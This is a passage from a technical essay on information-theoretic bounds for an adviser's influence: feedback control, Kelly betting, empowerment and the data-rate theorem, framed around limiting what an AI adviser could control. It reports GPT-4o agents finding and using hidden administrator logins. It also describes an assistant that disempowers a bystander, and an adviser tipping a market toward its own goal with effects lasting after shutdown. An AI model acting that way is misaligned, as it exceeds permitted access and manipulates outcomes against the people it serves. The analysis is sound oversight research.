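loss(unlinked) − loss(adviser) ≤ I(X;A) + correction

The best blind policy's loss is no greater than the unlinked policy's, so the inequality also holds with the best blind policy as the baseline. That version is weaker but doesn't require knowing how often the adviser gives each answer.

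In one example, it rains on half of all days, and an adviser can tell the reader to go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. The goal is for the reader to go out suitably equipped, and X' records only whether this happens. An adviser that always says "stay at home" makes failure certain, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather leaves no uncertainty about the outcome. The blind term B in the Touchette–Lloyd bound is therefore 1 bit. An adviser that always gives the right advice also removes 1 bit, so the original theorem can't show that this adviser knows anything about the weather.

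Under the new baseline, reliable failure is no advantage. Always saying "take the umbrella" has infinite loss, because it never succeeds on a dry day. The best blind policy chooses between umbrella and no umbrella with equal probability, so it succeeds half the time in either kind of weather and has a loss of 1 bit. A perfect adviser has no loss and no correction, so the theorem shows that its answers carry at least 1 bit about the weather, and they carry exactly 1 bit.

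Without the correction, the inequality would be false for imperfect advisers. Suppose the adviser recommends the wrong equipment on 1% of days, whatever the weather. Its loss is log₂(1/0.99) = 0.014 bits. This is an improvement of 0.986 bits on the baseline, which is more than the 1 − h(0.01) = 0.919 bits its answers carry about the weather. The correction grows with the square root of the adviser's remaining loss and is larger when individual observations are rare.

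A second example has six possible faults in a computer service and five repairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the faults are equally likely, four of the repairs fix one fault each, and the fifth fixes the other two. X' records only whether the service is running again. An adviser that always recommends the right repair reduces the entropy from log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits to zero. However, suppose the fault is equally likely to be any of the five that a single-fault repair doesn't fix. If that repair is used, the service is certain to stay down, which removes log₂ 5 = 2.322 bits. This is the blind term, so the original theorem shows only that the adviser has at least 2.585 − 2.322 ≈ 0.26 bits of information.

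In the new theorem, the best blind policy uses each single-fault repair one time in six and the double repair one time in three. Its loss is

(4/6) log₂ 6 + (2/6) log₂ 3 = 2.25 bits

The perfect adviser has exactly that much information, which is the least it could have. If the repairs overlap in more complicated ways, the best blind mixture may have no simple formula. An analyst can then start with equal probabilities for all the answers and repeatedly raise the probability of those that do most to reach the goal. After t rounds, the calculated loss is at most log₂(number of answers)/t bits above the lowest possible loss.

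The new theorem also gives the right figure for the 50-bit password. A blind adviser opens the lock with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, a loss of 50 bits, so an adviser that always opens it must have 50 bits of information. The theorem is much less helpful for the adviser that knows the password 2% of the time. That adviser's loss is 5.6 bits, 44 bits better than the baseline, but it has only 0.86 bits of information, so the correction has to cover the other 43.5 bits. An adviser with little information on average can therefore make a rare success much more likely than a blind adviser would.

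### Why expected utility has no direct version

Replacing entropy reduction with the gain in expected utility would make the information term in the Touchette–Lloyd bound redundant. The bound would be the largest gain from any blind policy and any starting distribution, plus the information term, but the adviser's gain could never exceed the first part alone. For each state x and answer a, there is some average change in utility, and the adviser's overall gain is a weighted average of these changes, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the largest occurs with state x₀ and answer a₀, a blind adviser can achieve it by always giving a₀ in a world that always starts in x₀.

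In the password example, this means a blind adviser that always makes the same guess, in a world where that guess is right. The resulting bound is only that no adviser can do better than one that has the right password. Entropy behaves differently because a mixture of two perfectly predictable outcomes can be unpredictable. An adviser that sees a coin and always turns it to heads reduces its entropy more than any blind adviser could from any starting distribution. Information affects the utility bound only if the comparison keeps the actual starting distribution, as the D√(I/2) bound does.

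### Betting with a private wire

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games before the bookmakers know them. The teams are evenly matched, and a winning bet doubles the stake. If the wire is perfect, the gambler bets everything each time, so each one-bit tip doubles the gambler's money. After N games, the gambler has 2ᴺ times the original stake. After 20 games, that is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times the original stake.

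If the wire is wrong 11% of the time, betting everything is dangerous. Over twenty games it gives the highest expected wealth, about 102,000 times the stake, but the gambler has a 90% chance of ending with nothing. Kelly instead maximises the long-run growth rate, the average of log₂(wealth after a game / wealth before it). The gambler should bet 0.89 − 0.11 = 78% of current wealth on each tip, and the growth rate is then

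1 − h(0.11) = 0.5 bits per game

which is exactly the mutual information between the tip and the result. Twenty such tips carry 10 bits, and if the share of correct tips is close to 89%, they multiply the stake by about 1,000.

Kelly extends this to events with many possible results. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should divide all the money among the results in proportion to their probabilities given the tip, whether or not the odds match the true probabilities. In both cases, the tip raises the growth rate by exactly its mutual information with the result.

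When the bookmaker takes a cut, the increase can be smaller but never larger. For example, if a winning bet returns 1.9 times the stake instead of twice, a perfect one-bit tip raises the growth rate by 0.93 bits, and twenty such tips multiply the stake by about 376,000.

An adviser that gives financial tips could therefore have a very large effect with very few bits, and the theorem limits only the factor by which wealth grows. Twenty perfect tips could turn £100 into £105 million. In practice this growth would stop at some point because, as Kelly notes, heavy betting on a favourable result lowers its odds. He adds that something similar probably happens in stock markets.

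The result also requires that the gambler can reinvest winnings and vary the size of the bets. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest what he wins. He should bet the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return, and his winnings add up instead of compounding. Twenty perfect tips at even odds would earn him 20 dollars.

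## Computing an adviser's empowerment

An adviser's empowerment is the channel capacity from its answers to the later state of the world. Someone assessing the adviser may not know its goal or have a record of its past behaviour, but needs neither to compute this capacity, which depends only on how the reader and the world respond to each possible answer. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the term in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. They wanted a general measure of how well placed an animal or robot is, and observed that a bacterium has more options with more sugar, a chimpanzee with more status and a person with more money.

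### Definition and a first example

If an agent takes n actions in a row, its n-step empowerment is

max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; X')

where X' is the state after the last action. Klyubin and colleagues used the reading of the agent's own sensor for X', because they wanted a measure that an organism could calculate from the inside. That choice would mislead anyone assessing an adviser. An adviser that never learns what its readers did has no empowerment over its own sensor, even if a whole city obeys it. X' therefore has to describe the world.

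Empowerment is a maximum over every way of choosing the actions, so it measures potential influence. Suppose an adviser has answered "yes" every day for a year. The mutual information between its answers and the outcomes is zero because the answers never varied. But the adviser's empowerment is positive if the reader would have acted differently after a "no", and a record of harmless behaviour does not lower it.

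When every sequence of actions has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results. A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, describes an agent on an endless square grid. At each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Its empowerment is therefore 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but many end in the same cell.

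### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Counting results is not enough when the same action can have several. The usual method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, set out for this purpose. For an adviser, the steps are:

1. Give every answer the same probability.
2. Work out the overall distribution of outcomes that these probabilities produce.
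3. For each answer a, calculate d(a), the divergence of the outcome distribution after a from the overall one. Answers with distinctive results have a high d(a).
4. Multiply the probability of each answer by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and continue until the figures settle.

In each round, the average of d(a), weighted by the probabilities of the answers, is the mutual information. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) explains that this average never falls from one round to the next and converges to the capacity. The capacity lies between this average and the largest d(a), so the user can stop once the gap between the two is small enough. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) proves that no general procedure can determine how close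 the probabilities themselves are to the best ones, so there is no similar stopping rule for them.

Suppose a manager never launches a product after the adviser says "no" and launches it half the time after a "yes". The algorithm then runs as follows.

| Round | Share of "yes" answers | d(yes) | d(no) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 46.4% | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
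| 3 | 44.1% | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 40% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The algorithm shifts probability towards "no", whose result is certain, until both answers are equally informative. The adviser's empowerment over the launch is 0.322 bits.

### A reader who usually follows the advice

A simpler reader does what a yes-or-no adviser says with probability q, and the opposite otherwise. After either answer, the uncertainty about the reader's action is h(q). The action's own entropy is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the adviser gives both answers equally often. The capacity is therefore

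1 − h(q)

An adviser's empowerment is 0.53 bits if the reader follows its advice 90% of the time, 0.19 bits at 75%, 0.007 bits at 55% and zero at 50%. It is a full bit if the reader always follows the advice. It is also a full bit if the reader distrusts the adviser and always does the opposite, because an adviser that can predict this can get a "yes" by saying "no".

The probability q must describe how the reader responds to the answer, which can differ from how often the reader and adviser agree. Suppose a reader goes ahead 90% of the time after a "yes" and 80% of the time after a "no". If the adviser nearly always says "yes", the reader will appear to follow it about 90% of the time. But the adviser's empowerment is only 0.014 bits, because the reader usually goes ahead after a "no" too. Adviser and reader may also agree because both have seen the same evidence. Salge and colleagues therefore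 define the channel by intervention, in which someone sets the answer independently of everything else and observes what follows.

Knowing the reader can add to empowerment, just as seeing the coin on the table added a bit of control. If half of an adviser's readers always obey and the other half always do the opposite, its empowerment is zero when it can't tell them apart and 1 bit when it can. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that average empowerment never falls when the agent can distinguish more of the circumstances it acts in.

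The calculation also holds the reader's responses fixed while varying the adviser's behaviour. A reader may follow 90% of the advice because it has always been sensible. If the adviser began to say "yes" and "no" equally often regardless of the merits, as the capacity calculation allows, the reader would probably notice and q would fall. The figure of 0.53 bits describes what the adviser could do before that happened.

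With M options, suppose the reader takes the recommended one with probability q and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The capacity is then

log₂ M − h(q) − (1 − q) log₂ (M − 1)

| Number of options | Follows 90% of the time | Follows 55% of the time | Never follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 1,024 | 8.53 | 4.51 | 0.001 |

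An adviser has almost no influence over a reader who follows 55% of yes-or-no advice. With 1,024 options, the same rate gives the adviser 4.51 bits of empowerment, because a reader choosing at random would pick the recommended option only once in 1,024 times. An adviser has more influence over a reader who always rejects the recommendation when there are fewer options, because rejecting one of two options determines the choice, while rejecting one of 1,024 leaves 1,023.

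The figures also depend on what the reader does after rejecting the advice. If the funding agency follows 90% of recommendations and otherwise funds one known favourite, the adviser's empowerment is 9.0 bits instead of 8.53. A fixed fallback adds less randomness to the outcome, so the adviser's answer is easier to infer from it.

### What the number means

In the simplest reading, from *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent that can bring about any one of N distinguishable states at will has log₂ N bits of empowerment. An adviser with 3 bits can choose among eight futures, and someone who saw the result could tell which one it had chosen.

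A fraction of a bit is meaningful only over many cases. If a reader follows 90% of yes-or-no advice, the adviser can't be sure of any single decision. But over 1,000 separate decisions, it could choose among roughly 2⁵³¹ patterns of advice whose results an observer could almost always tell apart.

Like entropy, an adviser's empowerment doesn't measure how different or how important the possible futures are. It also doesn't show that the adviser would get what it wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two interfaces for a person with one of two goals. The first achieves the chosen goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about the goal. The second has its connections swapped, so it produces the other goal's outcome instead. The outcome carries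 0.9 bits about the person's goal in both cases, but with the second interface the person never succeeds. Similarly, an adviser whose reader always does the opposite of what it advises has a full bit of empowerment, but gets the wrong result every time until it finds out.

### Time horizon and outcome variable

Empowerment depends on when we observe the world and what we record. In the grid world, a longer horizon raises empowerment because the agent takes more actions. Klyubin and colleagues also tested a 100-cell maze, where empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits for one step and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits for ten, depending on the starting cell. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell from anywhere. Its empowerment is then log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits in every cell, so the measure no longer distinguishes a dead end from a central junction.

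An adviser that gives one answer takes no further actions, so if X' describes the whole world, measuring it later can't increase the adviser's empowerment. Any information the later world contains about the answer must have come through the earlier world. Suppose a company follows 90% of advice on whether to rent a building, and each year there is a 10% chance that it reverses its position. If X' records only whether the company currently rents the building, the adviser's empowerment is 0.53 bits at first, 0.32 after a year and 0.005 after ten years. By then, the original decision may have caused the company to succeed or fail, but this X' doesn't record that.

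When the record is partial, an adviser's empowerment can also rise over time. For example, an adviser tells a farmer which of four crops to sow, and the farmer always follows the advice. The next day the field looks bare whichever crop was sown, so the adviser's empowerment over a photograph of the field is zero. At harvest a photograph shows which crop was sown, so the empowerment is 2 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues used a box on the grid to show how empowerment depends on what X' includes. If the agent can push the box and X' includes the box's position, five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 near the box, because the agent can reach the same cell with the box in different places. If X' leaves out the box, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026)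 makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects which components of the future state count. Someone assessing an adviser also has to choose which effects to include in X', and any effect left out adds nothing to the result.

### Estimates for language-model agents

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of each outcome given each action, which nobody has for an AI system that browses the web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead estimates effective empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states under its actual behaviour. Effective empowerment drops the maximum from the definition of empowerment, so it measures the influence the agent exerts, which can be far below capacity.

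EELMA converts text from recorded runs into lists of numbers, so that descriptions of the same situation come out similar. It then trains one network to pick out the observation that actually followed from a set of decoys, given only the current observation. A second network does the same but also receives the agent's action. EELMA estimates empowerment from how much knowing the action improves the result. In small text games where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with them.

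In a grid game, removing the prompt's instructions to reason step by step before acting reduced the model's effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, Song and colleagues compared four models from 2024 and 2025. Estimated empowerment closely tracked task performance in three of the four domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. It did not track performance closely in the fourth, online shopping, where they suspect the difficulty was reasoning about prices.

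They also tested whether the measure could flag an agent gaining access. In 137 of 182 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o found an administrator's login details on a hidden page and used them. Typing valid details scored an average of 0.268 bits, while invalid attempts scored −0.094. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an error of the approximation.)

High empowerment scores did not always indicate useful control. One model scored high on a copy of the forum site Reddit partly because 40% of its runs went to outside websites. On a customer-service test where every model failed over 90% of tasks, the smallest models had the highest empowerment scores because they invented invalid commands and received varied error messages.

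All these agents act by clicking, typing and calling software tools. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture indirect influence on other people's beliefs, decisions and actions, which is the only kind of influence an adviser has. A comparable estimate for an adviser would need data on what readers did after different answers.

### Training assistants to raise the user's empowerment

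Other researchers have used the user's empowerment as a training objective. An assistant can then try to widen the user's options without having to work out what the user wants.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. Their method, Empower, cuts a program off at a random point. A language model then calculates the probability of the text that follows, and Empower finds the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to suggest that continuation and then stop, leaving the next real choice to the programmer. The reasoning is that a keystroke can't carry more information about the finished program than its own entropy, so typing predictable text gives the programmer little influence.

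In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to one that suggested up to 20 tokens at a time. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The threshold in this study was one in 16, so each continuation in the training data carried less than 4 bits by the model's own probabilities. In simulations where another language model played the programmer, Empower raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over conventionally fine-tuned assistants.

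These results support stopping early, but they are weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective, because entropy is only an upper limit on influence. A variable's name can be hard to predict without affecting what the program does, yet Empower would leave that choice to the programmer too.

Maximising true empowerment can also go wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that chooses between two set-ups for a person who has one of four goals. In the first, the person can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps. That allows 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits, but the switches serve none of the goals. In the second, the person can achieve one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or do nothing. That allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would choose the first set-up.

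An assistant that helps its user may reduce other people's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations of an assistant, a user and a bystander on a small grid with movable boxes. The assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run.

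Another version of the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals.

### Whether adviser and reader can both gain

Suppose four unmarked doors lead to four offices, and a visitor doesn't know which door leads to which office. Without help, the visitor can't control which office they reach, so their empowerment is zero. The visitor then asks for a particular office, and an adviser that knows the layout names a door. If the adviser is honest and the visitor trusts it, the visitor can reach any of the four offices by asking for it, so the visitor's empowerment rises to 2 bits. The adviser's empowerment also rises from zero to 2 bits, because it could send the visitor to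 any office by choosing which door to name.

So both can rise together, because each figure measures what one party could do while the other keeps to its present behaviour. They can't both use that control in full. If R is the office the visitor wants, then

I(R;X') + I(G;X'|R) ≤ H(X') ≤ 2 bits

The first term measures how much the visitor's wish determines the outcome, and the second measures how much the adviser's goal determines it once the wish is known. The visitor's wish accounts for all 2 bits if the adviser is honest, and for none if the adviser always sends visitors where it wants.

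Trust and honesty affect the two figures differently. If the visitor follows an honest adviser only 90% of the time and otherwise picks another door at random, both figures fall to 1.37 bits, as in the table for four options. If the visitor always obeys but the adviser names a wrong door 10% of the time, only the visitor's empowerment falls to 1.37 bits. The adviser's empowerment stays at 2 bits because it could still send the visitor to any door. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* likewise reports that an agent's empowerment fell when it interacted with another agent whose behaviour was hard to predict.

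Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* why a reader can't benefit from advice without giving the adviser influence. They define an agent's plasticity as the information that flows from its observations to its actions. When two parties exchange signals, one party's empowerment over the other equals the other's plasticity. If a reader's actions never depend on the advice, the adviser can neither manipulate nor help the reader through it.

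Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same interval can't total more than the information its actions or its observations could carry, whichever is smaller. The visitor takes two actions, asking and walking, and makes two observations, the named door and the office. Each action or observation has four possibilities and so carries up to 2 bits, which makes the limit 4 bits. With an honest adviser, the visitor reaches this limit, with 2 bits of empowerment and 2 of plasticity. The limit applies only when both quantities cover the same interval, so a reader can be open to influence at one time and influential at another.

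Advice that teaches can reduce the adviser's later empowerment. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test of whether AI assistants can guide a student without giving away the answer, and links this kind of learning to the user's empowerment. In the building, the adviser could give the visitor a map of all four doors. If the map is right, the visitor can reach any office on later visits without asking, so the adviser's empowerment over those visits falls to zero. Naming one door takes 2 bits, while a map takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits because the offices can be in 24 different orders. A strict limit on the length of answers could therefore keep the visitor dependent on the adviser.

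## Repeated advice and continuing control

Readers usually consult an adviser many times, while the Touchette–Lloyd bound covers one answer followed by one change in the world. The obvious extension applies the bound to each answer and adds up the results:

H(X₁) − H(Xₙ₊₁) ≤ nB + Σ I(Xₜ;Aₜ)

Here Xₜ is the world just before answer number t, and Aₜ is that answer. This sum can greatly overstate how much information the adviser supplies. Suppose a valve has jammed, either open or shut with equal chance, and stays that way for 30 days. If an adviser reports the valve's position every day, the sum is 30 bits, although the reader learns only one bit, from the first report.

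The sum can also be too small if X leaves out what the reader remembers. An adviser sees a fair coin on a table. On Monday it sends a random digit, 0 or 1. On Tuesday it sends the same digit if the coin shows heads and the other digit if it shows tails. Neither digit alone reveals anything about the coin, so both information terms are zero, and B is zero as in the earlier coin examples. But a reader who remembers Monday's digit can turn the coin over whenever the two digits differ, so it always ends up heads and its entropy falls by 1 bit.

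Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, calls the multi-step inequality "very weak" for this kind of reason. The inequality omits correlations between earlier measurements and the present control, so some policies may violate it. Bania also measures the gain against the best blind policy from the actual starting distribution, a baseline that can make the inequality fail even for a single step. In Bania's own result, which treats the sequence as a whole, the expected cost can fall below that of the best blind policy only if the full series of control actions shares information with the full course of events. How far it can fall depends on the problem.

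An early answer can also produce information that a later one uses. In one of Bania's examples, a number starts at 1 and the controller has two steps to bring it to 0. The controller chooses an amount to add at each step, but the system may reverse the sign of both amounts. If the chance of reversal is one half, a controller that can't observe the number can't get the expected squared error below 1. A controller that can observe it can first add any amount other than zero, see which way the number moves, and then bring it exactly to 0. Similarly, an adviser that doesn't know whether a reader will follow its advice or do the opposite can find out by making a harmless recommendation first.

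### Counting only new information

In 2004 Touchette and Lloyd proposed a version in which every term is conditional on the earlier answers:

H(Xₜ|past) − H(Xₜ₊₁|past) ≤ B + I(Xₜ;Aₜ|past)

By this measure, the first report on the valve carries 1 bit and the other 29 carry 0 bits. In the coin example, Monday's digit carries 0 bits and Tuesday's carries 1 bit.

For control in continuous time, the bound uses mutual information conditioned on the past. An adviser that reports on the valve every second gives 1 bit of ordinary mutual information each time, or 86,400 bits a day, and the figure grows without limit as the interval shrinks. Ordinary mutual information also gives the wrong result for blind control. A heater on a fixed timer measures nothing, but the room tends to be warm when the heater is on because the heater has been warming it. Conditioning on the heater's past removes this correlation.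 Under the resulting bound, entropy can fall no faster than the best rate blind control can achieve plus the rate at which new information arrives.

Repeating the single-answer proof at each step gives a total for n answers:

H(X₁) − H(Xₙ₊₁) ≤ nB + Σ I(Xₜ;Aₜ|past)

This holds even if the reader remembers earlier answers, as long as B is the maximum over both the answers and everything the reader might remember.

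*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) collects results of the same form for physical systems. The entropy that a controller removes by using information is the sum of these conditional terms. Equivalently, it is the joint entropy of all the control actions minus the part that comes from errors and noise. Adding the terms without conditioning is correct only if the effect of each action has disappeared by the next measurement.

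Suppose an adviser reports every day which side of a coin is up. Nobody adjusts the coin, but each night there is an 11% chance that something turns it over. Twenty reports contain 20 bits if we count each one separately. But after the first day, each report adds only h(0.11) = 0.5 bits to what the reader knew, so the total is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 bits. If someone tossed the coin every night, all 20 bits would be new.

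Cao and Feito list extending this accounting to performance measures other than entropy as an open problem. They do report limits for one device, a ratchet that drives particles in one direction by switching a force field on and off. Feedback can increase the particles' speed by at most a constant times the square root of the information per step, and the power output by at most a constant times that information.

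### The data-rate theorem

Some systems become less predictable unless somebody keeps correcting them. For these, the data-rate theorem gives what Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) describe as the smallest rate of feedback above which stabilisation is possible. Tatikonda and Mitter published a version in 2004, as did Nair and Evans. Suppose that at each step a linear system multiplies deviations in its different directions by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on. A controller can stabilise it only if the channel from the system to the controller has a capacity of

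C > Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step

where the sum covers only the factors larger than 1 in size. With factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the threshold is 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits. The third direction needs no information because deviations in it shrink by themselves.

The simplest unstable example is

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

where x is the distance from a target and u is the reader's correction. Suppose the adviser sees x exactly, while the reader knows only that it lies in an interval of width w. With M possible answers, the adviser can say which of M equal parts of the interval contains x. The reader then chooses the correction that will centre that part on the target, and the doubling stretches it to a width of 2w/M.

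With two answers, or one bit, the new width is w again. One bit exactly offsets the doubling and leaves nothing over to bring x closer to the target. If outside disturbances also add a width d at every step, then

new width = 2w/M + d

and one bit is no longer enough even to keep x within bounds. The table starts from a width of 8, with d = 1.

| Possible answers | Bits per step | Width after 1 step | After 10 steps | In the long run |
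|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 17 | 9,215 | grows exponentially |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 18 | grows by 1 each step |
| 3 | 1.58 | 6.33 | 3.09 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.01 | 2 |

The Touchette–Lloyd bound gives the same threshold. A fixed answer only shifts x, while the doubling adds 1 bit of entropy, so B is −1 bit. I(X;A) must therefore be at least 1 bit to keep the entropy from rising.

These widths assume that the disturbances have a known maximum. Without one, a large disturbance will eventually carry x outside the interval, where the agreed answers no longer describe it. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) solve this by sometimes using an answer to report whether x is still inside. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and searches ever larger intervals until it finds x. They prove that a system with growth factor a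 needs exactly ⌊a⌋ + 1 possible messages, where ⌊a⌋ means a rounded down to a whole number. A factor of 2 therefore needs three messages, and any factor of at least 1 but less than 2 needs two. Their proof assumes that these messages are the controller's only information about the system.

Martins and Dahleh show in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* that the channel's spare capacity above the threshold limits how well the controller can suppress disturbances. If the threshold is 1 bit and the channel carries 1.5, the remaining half bit is enough to halve the disturbances over half of all frequencies, or to reduce them by a smaller factor over a wider range.

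Martins and Dahleh also note that capacity above the threshold may not be enough if the channel is unreliable. Suppose answers are 1,000 bits long but the reader misses 30% of them at random, which leaves a capacity of 700 bits per step. Each missed answer doubles the deviation and quadruples its square. A run of k missed answers has probability 0.3ᵏ and multiplies the square by 4ᵏ, so its contribution to the average grows as 1.2ᵏ. The mean squared deviation therefore has no upper limit, however long the answers are, so an adviser that needs to hold something unstable in place depends on a reader who rarely ignores its answers.

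### Holding a chaotic system near a target

Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to the logistic map, a simple model of a population that rises and falls from year to year:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

Here x is the population as a share of its maximum and r is a growth setting. At r = 3.7825 the population fluctuates irregularly. A population of exactly 0.7356 would stay there, but small deviations grow. The controller measures x and, whenever x is close to 0.7356, adjusts r slightly to push it back.

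An interval of possible populations widens by an average factor of 2^λ at each step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If every available setting stretches the interval, the blind term is negative. Touchette and Lloyd conclude that the controller needs at least λ bits per step, where λ is the smallest exponent among the available settings. To hold x within an interval of width ε, the controller has to measure x to within ε × 2^(−λ). For this target, λ is 0.59 bits and the stretching factor is 1.5, so keeping the population within a range of 0.015 requires measurements to within 0.01.

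They simulated about 10,000 trajectories for each of four targets, with exponents from 0.25 to 0.79 bits. The controlled range was always at least as wide as the bound requires, and only slightly wider when the sensor rounded x to the nearest cell of a grid. But the exponent is an average over the whole chaotic motion. Very close to the 0.7356 target, deviations grow by a factor of 1.78 per step, so the data-rate theorem gives a stricter requirement of 0.83 bits.

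In one run, the controller held the population near the target from step 50 to step 150. The irregular fluctuations returned as soon as the controller stopped, so the hundred steps of control had not made the next step any easier.

### The passive entropy rate

The data-rate theorem gives a threshold for stability, but not the information needed for a given precision. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, provide a bound that covers precision, randomness and nonlinear systems. Without control, the system has to be Markovian, which means that its next change depends only on its present state. The controller adds its own changes and may use the entire history of the system and of its own actions. Together they have to produce a steady state, in which the probability of each condition no longer changes. The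 bound is then

İ ≥ Ṡₚ

Ṡₚ is the passive entropy rate, the rate at which the system's entropy would start to rise if the control stopped. İ is the transfer entropy rate from the system to the control actions, which measures how much the system's history helps predict the next action once the earlier actions are known.

In a steady state the entropy is constant, so the controller has to remove entropy as fast as the uncontrolled dynamics add it. The controller acts by shifting the state, and a shift that carries no new information about the state can't make it more predictable. The entropy removed in each short interval therefore can't exceed the new information about the state in the control action.

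One of their examples is a bit that flips at random, like a coin that something turns over at an average rate of γ times a day. To keep it heads for a fraction ρ of the time, the controller needs at least

γ(2ρ − 1) log₂(ρ/(1 − ρ)) bits per day

If the coin flips once a day on average, keeping it heads 70% of the time takes at least 0.49 bits a day, 90% takes 2.5 bits, 99% takes 6.5 bits and 99.9% takes 9.9 bits. An adviser whose answers carry 5 bits a day therefore can't keep the coin heads 99% of the time for a reader who can't see it. The controller that needs the least information sometimes turns the coin from heads to tails, because a controller that never made this mistake would have to distinguish the two sides more sharply. For 90% heads, it makes this mistake an average of 0.11 times for each day the coin spends showing heads.

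The bound also applies to stable targets. Leighton and colleagues consider a particle on a surface shaped like a Mexican hat. The particle is unstable on the central peak, where the data-rate theorem sets a minimum on the information the controller needs. It is stable in the trough around the peak, so the theorem's minimum there is zero, but holding the particle more tightly than the trough does still takes some information. If the controller aims to spread the particle more widely than it would spread by itself, the passive entropy rate can be negative, and the controller may need no information.

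Leighton and colleagues leave the problem of moving a system from one state to another for future work. This omission matters for an adviser, because the effect of one piece of advice may last without further control.

### Holding an outcome and tipping it

Suppose two messaging services share a market and people prefer the service that others use, so any lead over an equal split doubles every quarter until one service has the whole market. Chance events also move each service's share by up to half a percentage point either way. A ministry with no usage figures subsidises whichever service the adviser names, by the amount the adviser names.

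To preserve competition, an adviser has to hold the market near an equal split. The table above describes this system, with widths in percentage points. If the adviser can choose among three answers each quarter, it can keep both services between 48.5% and 51.5%. That takes 1.58 bits every quarter, or 63 bits over ten years. With only two answers, the possible range of market shares grows by one point each quarter, so a range of 46% to 54% becomes 26% to 74% after ten years. If the adviser with three answers stops advising, either service could have the whole market within five quarters.

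Now suppose the adviser's goal is for the first service to win. When the two are level, it recommends one subsidy that raises the first service's share to 51%, one point above an equal split. Each quarter that lead doubles, and random variation can reduce it by at most half a point. The lead is therefore at least 1.5 points after one quarter, then 2.5, 4.5, 8.5, 16.5 and 32.5, and by the seventh quarter the first service has the whole market. Without the advice, each service would have been equally likely to win. The adviser needed one bit to choose the winner, and the result lasts even after the adviser is switched off.

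A limit on the rate of answers can therefore prevent an adviser from keeping the market stable, but not from destabilising it. Whether an outcome needs continuing control depends on whether it would last after the advice stops. Keeping an investigator deceived while new evidence arrives every week probably requires repeated adjustments. But a secret remains public once it has been published, and a bank that has collapsed in a run doesn't recover when the rumour ends.

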